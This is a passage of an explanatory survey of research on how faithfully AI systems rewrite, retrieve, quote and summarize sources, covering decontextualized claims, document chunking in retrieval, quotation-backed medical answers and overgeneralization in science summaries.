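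The best model in the 2021 study rewrote sentences correctly and sufficiently 67.5% of the time, compared with 78.5% for human annotators. It usually failed by leaving out a needed edit and rarely invented anything. Newer models do better. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) reports that a language model's judgments and rewrites were sound for 76 of the 80 sentences reviewed.

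### How much context to add

A rewrite can also contain too much. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, studied this in automatic fact-checking, where software often splits a text into short statements and looks for evidence for each one. One of their examples can be written in four ways:

1. She was a medalist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986.
2. Ann Jansson was a medalist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986.
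3. Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, was a medalist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986.
4. Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer who was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF, was a medalist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986.

The first version fails Choi and colleagues' first condition. Their annotators would usually replace "she" with the name and could add a description if they thought it helped. Gunjal and Durrett argue that the name alone is not enough when several people share it, because a checker could find a page about a different Ann Jansson and wrongly mark the claim as supported. The third version prevents this mistake. The fourth identifies her beyond doubt, but the checker then needs a document that also gives her birthday and club, which few reports on an athletics championship would include.

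They call the third version a *molecular fact*. It must be specific enough to have only one meaning. Among the rewrites that meet this condition, it should be the one with the most supporting documents, meaning the rewrite *m* with the largest |*E*(*m*)|, where *E*(*m*) is the set of documents that fully support *m*.

This rule makes a claim easy to check, but not necessarily informative. If the inspector had mentioned the speed limit in a separate sentence, a program looking for the shortest unambiguous claim might choose "the old bridge is safe for cars." It would keep the limit only if it treated the second sentence as part of the meaning of the first.

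To see how often added context causes errors, Gunjal and Durrett had a model rewrite 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers. One claim, "The album was released in 2018," became a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. They then generated evidence that supported the original claim but did not mention the added detail, here that the album was a compilation. A checker that had accepted the original rejected the rewrite, although the release date was right. After manual review, they concluded that such unnecessary additions affected 1.7% of claims when the prompt discouraged extra detail and 9.6% when it did not.

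Too little context was the bigger problem for people who share a name. On 726 such claims, a checker was right 68.7% of the time with the bare statements and 74.7% with molecular facts. A simple prompt to add context did slightly better, at 76.2%, but a manual review of 25 claims found that 56% of its rewrites contained too much context, compared with 24% for molecular facts. The evidence therefore suggests that molecular facts balance accuracy and added context better than the simple prompt, but not that they are more accurate. The molecular method also relies on the model having information about another person with the same name.

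A model can also add details that the source does not contain. In three of the four faulty cases in the 2025 review, the model drew on outside knowledge, such as the fact that conventional vehicles have internal combustion engines. That detail is true but unfaithful to the source, like the election date in Maynez and colleagues' example.

*Efficient RAG with Intent-Aware Retrieval and Semantics-Preserving Chunking* (2026) presents a bolder rewrite as a successful repair. The original passage reads, "He then announced his resignation shortly after the investigation concluded." The repaired version names a prime minister and adds "weeks of public pressure" and "financial misconduct," but it no longer mentions that the investigation had ended. Even if the rest of the document supports every addition, that detail is lost, and the new sentence can't be quoted as the source's own words.

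### Documents cut into passages

The same problem arises in retrieval systems before anyone asks a question. These systems usually cut each document into passages, called chunks, often no longer than a paragraph or two. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, and the search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. The model normally processes each passage without the text around it.

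Some passages then become hard to find. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) gives the example "He became emperor in 1804," which a search for Napoleon may miss because his name is in an earlier paragraph. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) reports a real case in which the search found a passage saying the Philippines' location puts it at risk of natural disasters, but missed the continuation about typhoons, which called the Philippines only "the country."

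Other passages are easy to find but also easy to misread. A financial table may depend on a heading above it for the company and the year. In meeting minutes, the speaker's name may appear several paragraphs before the end of the speech. An insurance policy might list floods and wear and tear under the heading "What we do not cover." If the software cuts just below that heading, the passage reads like a list of what the policy covers.

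Exceptions are easy to lose because contracts often put them in a different section from the rule. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) tested models on questions about credit card agreements. The models were slightly less accurate with eight retrieved passages than with the full agreement, mainly because the passages left out conditions, exceptions or related sections.

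The search can also return a passage from the wrong document. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) searched 362 documents with questions about particular non-disclosure agreements. More than 95% of the passages that an ordinary system returned came from the wrong document. These agreements are nearly identical except for details like names and dates, which most of their passages don't repeat.

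A true passage about the wrong thing can mislead a model that would otherwise answer correctly. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models 959 multiple-choice questions, such as what a state's minimum wage was on a certain date. When a model answered a question correctly without help, they then showed it a true statement about a different year, place or namesake. The models switched to the matching wrong answer in 29.3% of cases. Adding the right passage reduced this to 0.9%, so the danger is greatest when the search returns only the wrong passage.

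The models were fairly small, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in those that offered it, so the strongest current models would probably do better. But every passage in the test stated which year, place or person it was about, and when asked directly, the models still recognized only 62.4% of the misleading passages as being about something else. A passage that has lost its heading gives a model even less information.

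### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to let neighboring passages overlap so that text near a cut appears in both, but *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (2026) found no measurable benefit from an overlap of 10% to 20%. A 20% overlap also produces 1.25 times as many passages to store. *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025), a study of chemistry texts, found that average scores fell as overlap increased and that the best settings used fairly large passages with little overlap. Overlap can repair a break between two sentences, but software that cuts only at the ends of sentences causes few such breaks. An overlap of a few lines also can't include a heading from two pages back.

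A system can also search with small passages but give the model the sentences around each match, or every passage under the same heading. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) describes two cases where this can still miss relevant text. A question about all types of leave needs the separate sections on annual leave, sick leave and home leave. In a long section without subheadings, the search may find only a passage or two from the middle and miss the definitions at the start or the conditions at the end.

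Another option is to split documents at section boundaries and put the headings in front of each passage. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) tested this in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* Because any added text changes the numbers that represent a passage, they gave some passages headings from other documents as a comparison. On a 100-point scale that rewards placing the relevant text near the top of the results, real headings beat mismatched ones by 1.0 point on Wikipedia articles and 1.6 on research papers. The gains are small but statistically significant, so the content of the headings matters. Splitting at section boundaries helped two to four times as much as adding the headings.

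A language model can also introduce each passage with a sentence or two explaining where it belongs. According to *CRAwLeR* (2026), a paper on legal search, the vendor Anthropic reported that in its own tests these introductions cut the rate at which searches missed relevant text by 35%, or by 67% when combined with keyword search and a second ranking step. Kuehlkamp and colleagues found that fixed-length passages with such introductions did worse than passages cut at section boundaries with nothing added.

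Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* introduced a benchmark in which context is meant to matter, and removed the document's subject from almost every passage in two of its eight tasks. On that benchmark, *ConTra* (Hou and Chen, 2026) raised the score from 64.8 to 85.3 out of 100 with short introductions from a small model trained to write them. On a broader set of tests, which included many passages that make sense alone, the same model raised the score only from 63.7 to 66.9. The gain was much larger on company filings, from 33.9 to 52.5, where many tables look alike without the company and year. Added context helps most in collections of near-identical documents, and much less in an encyclopedia.

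Context can even make a search worse. Late chunking runs the whole document through the embedding model before dividing it, so that each passage's embedding reflects the text around it. On questions about COVID-19 research, it lowered the score from 61.7 to 40.0, apparently because those questions already matched the technical terms in the right passage and the surrounding text added noise. When Hou and Chen stopped penalizing long introductions during training, the average introduction in their largest model grew from 18 tokens to 239. The score fell by almost 14 points because passages from the same document had become too similar.

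Introductions written by a model can also be wrong. Hou and Chen checked 200 by hand and found factual errors in 4.5%. When they trained the model without a reward for accuracy, the rate rose to 16%, but the search score fell only from 85.3 to 83.0. A search score measures whether the right passage comes back, and a false introduction can help with that. If someone asks about an executive's decision, an introduction that wrongly names that executive makes a passage about somebody else look more relevant. Developers who track only search scores could miss a large increase in false context.

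Hou and Chen's system leaves the original passage unchanged and puts the introduction in front of it, so a model can still quote the passage exactly. But a model that reads the two together could quote the introduction as if the document's author had written it, much as the *Times*'s tool presented a summary as a transcript. Software that checks quotations against the stored text would miss this error because that text includes the introduction, so it has to check them against the original document.

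## Medical answers backed by exact quotations

A nurse who asks an AI system for a patient's blood pressure target may not have time to open the guideline and find the passage that supports the answer. If the system quotes the guideline beside each claim, she can check the answer as she reads it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured how often models did this. Most models copied their quotations correctly, but the quotations often covered only part of the claim.

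### Four guidelines and 222 questions

The researchers used four American guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. They sampled 74 subsections and had a model write three questions about each: one asking for a fact, one about an invented patient, and one about how to explain the options to a patient. In one of the invented cases, a 62-year-old man with diabetes has a blood pressure of 145/90, and the model has to classify the reading.

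The conditions favored the models because the guidelines contained an answer to every question and a search step had already picked out relevant sections. About 92% of the time, these included the section the question was based on. All fourteen models received the same sections, so differences in searching could not affect the comparison. The researchers told the models to answer in two or three short sentences and to follow each claim with a marker naming a section and giving a short quotation from it. Each sentence had to make sense without its marker.

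### Counting certified claims

The evaluation takes each finished answer through four stages:

1. Software removes the markers, records where they stood and splits the text into sentences. A model then keeps the sentences that make a clinical claim and drops transitions, fragments and statements that the guidelines contain no answer.
2. Software assigns each citation to the closest claim before it. A claim with no citation fails.
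3. Software searches the cited section for the quotation. A claim fails if none of its quotations match.
4. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, decides whether the matching quotations support every point of the claim. It does this three times, and the majority verdict counts.

The third stage accepts exact, normalized and elided matches. Normalization ignores capitalization, extra spaces, the style of dashes and quotation marks, and leftover formatting from the guideline, such as bullets and reference numbers. In an elided match, the pieces around an ellipsis must appear in the section in the same order.

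The rule for ellipses lets an ellipsis replace any amount of a section, so it could accept a quotation that joins distant passages, as the BBC's clip of Trump did. The software also ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, so a model could insert a short word of its own between two ellipses. Neither gap had much effect here, since matches with ellipses made up at most 0.3% of the quotations from eleven of the models.

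The study's main measure is the *certified claim rate*, the share of all claims that pass every stage:

certified claim rate = claims fully supported by matching quotations ÷ all claims

Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims and attached a matching quotation to 645 of them, or 98.0%. The judge rated 244 of those as fully supported, 399 as partially supported and two as unsupported. The certified claim rate is therefore 244 ÷ 658 = 37.1%.

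| Model | Claims | With a matching quotation | Certified | After a search for more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 535 | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

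The top four models in the table had the study's highest rates, 72% to 78%. GPT-5 mini did slightly better than the larger GPT-5.4, and Opus 5 did much worse than both, so the rate does not simply rise with model size.

### When copying fails

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had trouble copying quotations. Only 69.0% of its 783 quotations matched, and about a third of those matches needed normalization. It also tended to put quoted text into its sentences instead of the markers and to end with an uncited recap.

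GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest rate, 13.2%, partly because of where it put its citations. It tended to group them at the end of the answer, but the researchers counted each citation only toward the nearest claim. When they let a citation cover up to five claims, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's claims with a citation rose from 49.6% to 86.3%. The strict rule is still reasonable, since a reader who finds five quotations at the end of a paragraph has to work out which one belongs to which claim.

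How well a model copies also depends on the source. In the clinical test, 97.4% of GPT-5.4's quotations matched. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), a study of software that drafts education plans for individual pupils, only 46.9% of the parents' remarks that GPT-5.4 extracted matched the interview transcript, or 59.4% ignoring punctuation. That test used just ten interviews. Results also vary widely between models. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had six models answer veterinary questions with excerpts from research articles, and the share of exact matches ranged from 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 42% for Mistral Small 4. A developer therefore can't assume that a model which copies guidelines well will copy transcripts well, so it is safer to run the software check on every answer.

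### Claims that go beyond their quotations

The judge also sorted the claims that lacked full support into four classes.

| Class | How the claim goes beyond the quotation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | It adds a point that the quotation does not mention | 87% |
| Strength inflation | It sounds firmer, for example "should" instead of "may consider" | 9% |
| Scope inflation | It applies advice for a subgroup to everyone | 4% |
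| Causal upgrade | It turns an association into a cause | under 1% |

*Shares of the 3,145 partially supported and unsupported claims from all fourteen models.*

Some of the unsupported additions were doses or start dates, the details a nurse would most want to check. Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, "started from 12 weeks' gestation," to lower her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Its quotation includes the dose and the purpose but not when to start. GLM-5.2 recommended two cholesterol-lowering drugs, with a dose range for each and the expected reduction, but its quotation contains no numbers.

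The aspirin quotation also leaves out who should get the advice, because it starts mid-sentence at "should be counseled." The full sentence is about people with hypertension who are pregnant or planning a pregnancy, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*, which reprints the recommendation. The judge's instructions let it take the patient's condition from the question, so an omission like this need not count against a claim.

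Long sentences are harder to support because they make more points. About half of Opus 5's claims with a matching quotation had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. The quotations fully supported 28% of these long claims for Opus 5 and 72% for GPT-5.4. For claims under 25 words, the figures were 59% and 81%. Length explains only part of the difference between the models. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5.4 but kept its own success rate at each length, its quotations would have fully supported about 45% of its claims instead of 38%, still far below GPT-5.4's 77%.

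Counting whole sentences is also harsh on a model that packs in a lot of information, because one missing detail fails the entire sentence. Kartáč and colleagues instead split each passage into separate claims and weight them by the harm an error could do, from 1 for no clinical consequence to 5 for direct harm to the patient. With *w* for a claim's harm rating, and *v* = 1 if its excerpts support it and 0 if they do not, the score is

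1 − Σ *w*^2.426 (1 − *v*) ÷ Σ *w*^2.426

They chose the exponent so that claims rated 5 carry half the total weight when all five ratings are equally common. A passage with one unsupported dose, rated 5, and three supported details, each rated 2, would score about 0.25. If the dose were supported and one of the details were not, the passage would score about 0.92. If the model had written either passage as a single sentence, the certified claim rate would count it as a failure.

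### Testing the 37% figure

Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran every model three times. Opus 5's certified claim rate was 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%, an average of 41%. They emphasize the 37.1% figure, which comes from its worst run.

They also tried two other judges. Opus 5's quotations fully supported 37.8% of the claims they accompanied according to DeepSeek V4 Flash, 38.9% according to GPT-5 mini and 29.6% according to Grok 4.3. Grok gave every model a lower score than the other judges did, and lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 73.5% to 53.6%. But all three judges put Opus 5 more than 30 percentage points behind GPT-5.4, so the gap between the two is much better established than either model's exact score.

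Two of the paper's authors then labeled 70 claims by hand without knowing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 91% and 89% of the claims, and with each other on 91%. Whenever one of them disagreed with the judge, the judge was stricter. Both accepted all 30 claims that it had rated as fully supported, but of the 30 it had rated as partially supported, one rated four as fully supported and the other rated five. If the same proportion held for Opus 5, its rate in the first run would be about 45% to 47%. But the sample is small, and in the veterinary study the human experts were generally stricter than the models about whether an excerpt supported a claim.

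The instructions to the models also lowered the scores because they called for a "SHORT verbatim passage," which makes it harder to cover a sentence with several points. When the researchers changed this to a passage that supports "EVERY point the claim makes," Opus 5's rate rose to 54.0%, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 both reached about 88%. The quotations became about 27% longer on average. A developer could make this change with almost no effort, but nearly half of Opus 5's claims would still lack full support.

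The researchers also checked whether the missing evidence was in the sections the models had read. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash those sections, along with each partially supported claim that contained an unsupported addition, and told it to copy out the missing support. It returned matching passages for 316 of Opus 5's 345 such claims. Adding these to the original 244 gives 560 of 658, or 85.1%. This suggests that Opus 5 took most of the extra details from the guidelines rather than inventing them. The 85.1% is less reliable than the certified claim rate because the software checked only that the new passages were exact copies, and the support judge never assessed them.

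If the claim is true but the quotation is incomplete, the nurse still has to take the start date for the aspirin on trust or open the guideline, which the quotation was supposed to save her from doing.

### Exceptions outside the quotation

A claim can pass all four stages and still misrepresent the guideline. The researchers' instructions to the models include a sample quotation: "The overarching blood pressure treatment goal is <130/80 mm Hg for all adults." The American Heart Association's summary of the same guideline, *Top Things to Know*, continues the sentence after "adults" with "additional considerations" for people who need institutional care, have a limited life expectancy or are pregnant. The recommendation that Guideline Central reprints for pregnant patients with chronic hypertension gives a different target, below 140/90.

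Suppose the nurse asks about a pregnant patient with chronic hypertension, and a model answers that the target is below 130/80, quoting the sentence up to the word "adults." The quotation matches the source exactly. The judge's instructions forbid it to use any other text as evidence, so it finds that the goal applies to "all adults" and has no reason to deduct marks. The answer is wrong for this patient, as other text in the same guideline shows.

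The study cannot show how often this happens. Its count of scope inflation has the same limitation, because a claim is counted only if the quotation itself states the narrower scope. If a model drops a qualifier from both the claim and the quotation, the two agree and the claim passes. The true share of claims that overstate the guideline's scope could therefore be higher than the table suggests. The revised instruction would not help, since it requires text that supports the claim but doesn't require text that limits it. The researchers caution that a fully supported claim may be incomplete or unsafe.

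They could test for this with much of what they already have. In the search for missing evidence, a model received the full sections and looked for passages that support the claim. It could also look for passages that limit the claim, much as the opposing lawyer does under Rule 106. But the model would find the target for pregnant patients only if the original search had returned the section containing that target.

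### Trained quotation and quotation by position

GopherCite, DeepMind's 2022 model that wrote answers with quotations, was also trained on judgments made without the rest of the source. Raters checked each answer against its quotation and the page title. A second model, which learned to predict the raters' preferences and picked the best of several answers, did not receive the rest of the document either. The training therefore rewarded quotations that would convince someone who had not read the source. With the best settings, raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers to short factual questions, and 67% of its answers to questions that needed an explanation, both plausible and supported. Menick and colleagues acknowledged that such a system can cherry-pick its evidence, and suggested adding another model to look for quotations against the claim.

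Other systems copy quotations from the source instead of generating them. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built one that answers questions about research papers using only passages copied from them. It cannot invent a sentence, but it often selects the wrong words. The best version scored 53.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines how much of the selected text was relevant with how much of the relevant text it selected. The best large language model they tested scored 48.7.

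Anthropic reports that in its own tests, its *Citations* feature, which copies text by position, produced more complete and more accurate citations than instructing a model to quote. It gives no figures. Developers can put background about a document in a separate field that the model can read but not cite, which prevents the model from quoting a machine-written introduction as if the document's author had written it. Anthropic does not guarantee a citation for every item in an answer, so developers have to check for missing ones.

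In the clinical test, copying by position would have fixed Haiku 4.5's inexact quotations. Opus 5 had none to fix, since all 1,065 of its quotations already matched. Quoting whole sentences, the smallest unit the feature allows for plain text, might still have helped Opus 5. The aspirin quotation would then have included who the advice is for, and the blood pressure quotation would have included the goal's "additional considerations." The 140/90 target for pregnant patients would still have been missing, because it is in a separate recommendation.

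## Science summaries that claim more than the study found

A clinical trial tests particular doses on particular patients for a limited time. These limits are the *scope* of its result, and a summary that omits them turns a finding about the people in the trial into a claim about everyone with the disease. Summaries of guidelines can make the same mistake, for example by giving the general blood pressure target without the separate one for pregnant patients, whom the general target does not cover.

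In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tried to measure how often models' summaries claim more than the study found. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. Their abstract reports that the three worst models overgeneralized "in 26–73% of cases," but that percentage measures something narrower than most readers will assume.

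### How the coders labeled a conclusion

Two coders marked each text as *restricted* or *generalized*. One broad claim about the results was enough to make a text count as generalized, and a claim could be broad in any of these ways:

- It is a *generic statement*, which describes a whole category in the present tense without a quantifier such as "many" or "75%." "Children like sweets" is generic, and could mean some children, most or all.
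- It reports a result in the present tense. One abstract said that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more daily premature atrial contractions" (early heartbeats) than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which sounds like a fact about coffee drinkers in general.
- It recommends something. "Patients benefit from this therapy" is a finding, while "doctors should recommend this therapy" is advice that the researchers may have held back on purpose.

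A third coder relabeled 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models. Agreement was high, with a kappa of at least 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

Peters and Chin-Yee give an example of a serious change from a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide:

| | Conclusion of the abstract | Llama 3.3's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | It "was superior to placebo" at improving blood sugar control | It "is an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control |
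| Patients | Youths with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin | Youths with type 2 diabetes |
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Missing |
| Duration | 26 weeks | Missing |
| Body mass index | No effect | Missing |

A doctor who reads only the summary sentence can't tell that the result covers half a year, or that the drug was compared with a placebo rather than another drug. The summary also adds the word "safe", although the abstract's conclusion does not mention safety.

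The paper also counts much milder changes as overgeneralizations. One abstract concluded that among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers than no surgery. DeepSeek's summary kept the patients, the comparison and the cautious word "associated," but changed "was" to "is."

### Rates for ten models

Peters and Chin-Yee gave the older models 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The newer models summarized only the medical half. The coders found a generalized conclusion in 20 of the 100 medical abstracts and in 88 of the other 100.

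The main measure is the percentage of summaries with a generalized conclusion minus the percentage of abstracts with one. When asked simply for a summary, DeepSeek included a generalized conclusion in 46% of its summaries of medical abstracts, compared with 20% of the abstracts themselves. The difference of 26 percentage points is the lowest figure in the published range. The other prompts either told the model to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step" or asked it to avoid inaccuracies.

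| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| GPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

*Percentage points above the 20% of medical abstracts that already had a generalized conclusion. A dash means that the researchers did not test the combination.*

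The Claude models did best. None of them differed significantly from the original abstracts, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close.

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to do worse. The rate of overclaiming rises from Llama 2 to Llama 3.3, across the three Claude models, and from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, is an exception. The comparison is uneven because the researchers reached the older models in this table through a programming interface and most of the newer ones through chat websites, which have settings that users can't see. Only the two Llama models ran under the same conditions, and the rate more than doubled from the older one to the newer.

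### How much depends on verb tense

For the older models, Peters and Chin-Yee also break the changes down by type. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that overgeneralized equals the number that changed from the past tense to the present. This is probably because a generic statement is in the present tense by definition, and recommendations are rarely in the past. The headline measure is therefore close to a test of whether a summary contains at least one result in the present tense.

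That makes the medical abstracts an unusually strict standard, since leading medical journals prefer the past tense. A summary that kept every dose and patient group would still fail if it used "is", and one that left out the dose could pass if it used "was". The scheme that Zhang and colleagues used for medical answers has separate categories for wider scope and stronger wording, but none for tense.

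In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study does not show models exaggerating evidence or misleading readers about the size of an effect. In his view, the models often relax the strict wording of abstracts, and whether that is a failure depends on what a summary is for. This is a fair criticism of the percentages, but it applies less to the dulaglutide summary, and the breakdown by type gives better evidence that models widen claims. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo introduced a generic statement in 51 of 200 summaries where the abstract had none, and left out the abstract's generic statements in 17. Recommendations contributed little, since the same model added them in five summaries and dropped them in seven.

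Generic statements are also normal in science writing, as the 88 abstracts from the general journals show. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that such statements can be justified and useful. They judged only whether each summary went beyond its source, not whether the study's evidence supported a broader claim. That is a reasonable standard when someone has asked for a summary of a particular text.

The source may already claim too much, though. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, in which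 47% to 71% of the abstracts, depending on the field, presented the results misleadingly. A faithful summary of such an abstract will repeat the exaggeration.

### Nearly five times the odds

Peters and Chin-Yee compared models with people using 100 medical articles that experts had summarized for other experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalized conclusions. The models' summaries were more likely than the human ones to contain them, with an odds ratio of 4.85.

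The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's:

odds ratio = [*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₂ ÷ (1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ is the share of model summaries with a generalized conclusion and *p*₂ is the share of human ones. If *p*₂ were 20%, the human odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives model odds of about 1.21, or a share of 55%, which is less than three times the human share. The 95% interval runs from 3.06 to 7.70, so the data are compatible with model odds from about three to almost eight times the human odds.

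Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that the chatbots were "five times more likely" than human experts to oversimplify findings. This wording follows the paper's abstract, which treats the odds ratio as a likelihood. The news story also uses a number that describes particular grammatical forms as if it described oversimplifying in general.

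The pooled figure combines very different results. The odds ratio relative to the human summaries was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through the programming interface, 17 for GPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The researchers left Claude, the best performer on abstracts, out of this comparison. The human summaries were also selective, because experts writing for other experts have less reason to exaggerate than a university press office does. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge this, and a comparison with press releases might have shown a much smaller gap.

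### Asking for accuracy

The accuracy prompt included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing." The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost double those with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26). The effect varied widely by model, with DeepSeek's rate rising from 26 to 67 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's falling from 11 to 4.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy in the prompt might make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that the prompt led some models to write longer summaries. One broad claim is enough to fail a summary, so a longer one has more chances to fail, and the analysis did not adjust for length.

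The researchers also varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At 0, the least random setting, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. The researchers therefore recommended low temperatures for scientific summaries. They also recommended using Claude models and instructing models to report results in the past tense.

### Does the effect persist in newer models?

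Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test on models from late 2025 or 2026, so the rates for those models are unknown. In the closest evidence, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a rewritten text sounds more or less certain than its source. This is a different property, because a summary can turn "may help" into "helps" without changing which patients it covers, or change which patients it covers while keeping "may help".

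In one task, models rewrote 397 single-sentence scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*. A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each rewrite with the original, without labels showing which was which. It compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

| Model | Certainty changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
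| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |

When rewriting findings, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 raised certainty more often than they lowered it. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it. The judge saw a change in only 23.9% of human-written news reports of the same findings, but those reporters had different information and goals.

Each verdict is uncertain on its own, because human annotators agreed only weakly with each other about which of two texts sounded more certain. The judge model tracked their average opinion better than a typical annotator did, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single verdict.

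Rewriting for a newspaper invites a confident style, but the problem also appeared when the task was closer to summarizing. On 500 whole abstracts, five smaller or older models raised the certainty of 11% to 23% of the claims and lowered it for 2% to 4%. Belem and colleagues regard this as initial evidence, because they have not fully checked the judge on longer texts. Repeated paraphrasing can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase, and of 40% after five, each working from the one before.

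Two of the 2025 findings did not carry over. At temperature 0, distortion of certainty went up rather than down, mostly because the rewrites sounded more certain. Instructions to preserve the meaning and avoid unsupported content reduced distortion instead of increasing it. Combined with an explicit instruction to preserve certainty, they lowered the average share of rewrites that changed the source's certainty, from 64.3% to 41.9% on the news task. Only the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases about equally common. The studies measured different things, so neither refutes the other, but a low temperature is no longer safe general advice.

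Prompts can also make models too cautious. This happened when *CalBrief* (2026), a small benchmark with 96 takeaways from groups of AI papers, tested an explicit policy for matching claims to the strength of the evidence.

Other recent tests of how well models report research had different results, partly because the tasks differed. *Faithful by Design* (2026) rated clinical trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six criteria. The models did worst on unsupported claims and tended to present results favorably. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found no hallucinations or distortions when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 75 answers to set questions about cancer research papers. A specific question about a paper's methods gives a model less room to generalize than an open request for a summary.

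*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 on a clinical consensus document about knee rehabilitation. Such a document is meant to give general advice, so it is a poor test of whether models turn findings into recommendations.

### How people and models read generic statements

The harm from a generic statement depends on how readers interpret it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each conclusion had a generic version ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), a past-tense version and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests." Participants rated on five-point scales how widely the conclusion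 applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to use or share it. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 50 separate chats each.

Overall, the generic versions seemed to apply more widely than the past-tense ones, by 0.36 points. Psychologists and biomedical researchers read generic statements more narrowly than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points. Both models gave higher ratings than laypeople, ChatGPT-5 by 0.25 points and DeepSeek by 0.53, although the team had predicted that laypeople would give the highest. A scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk" may therefore expect readers to assume limits that many of them don't.

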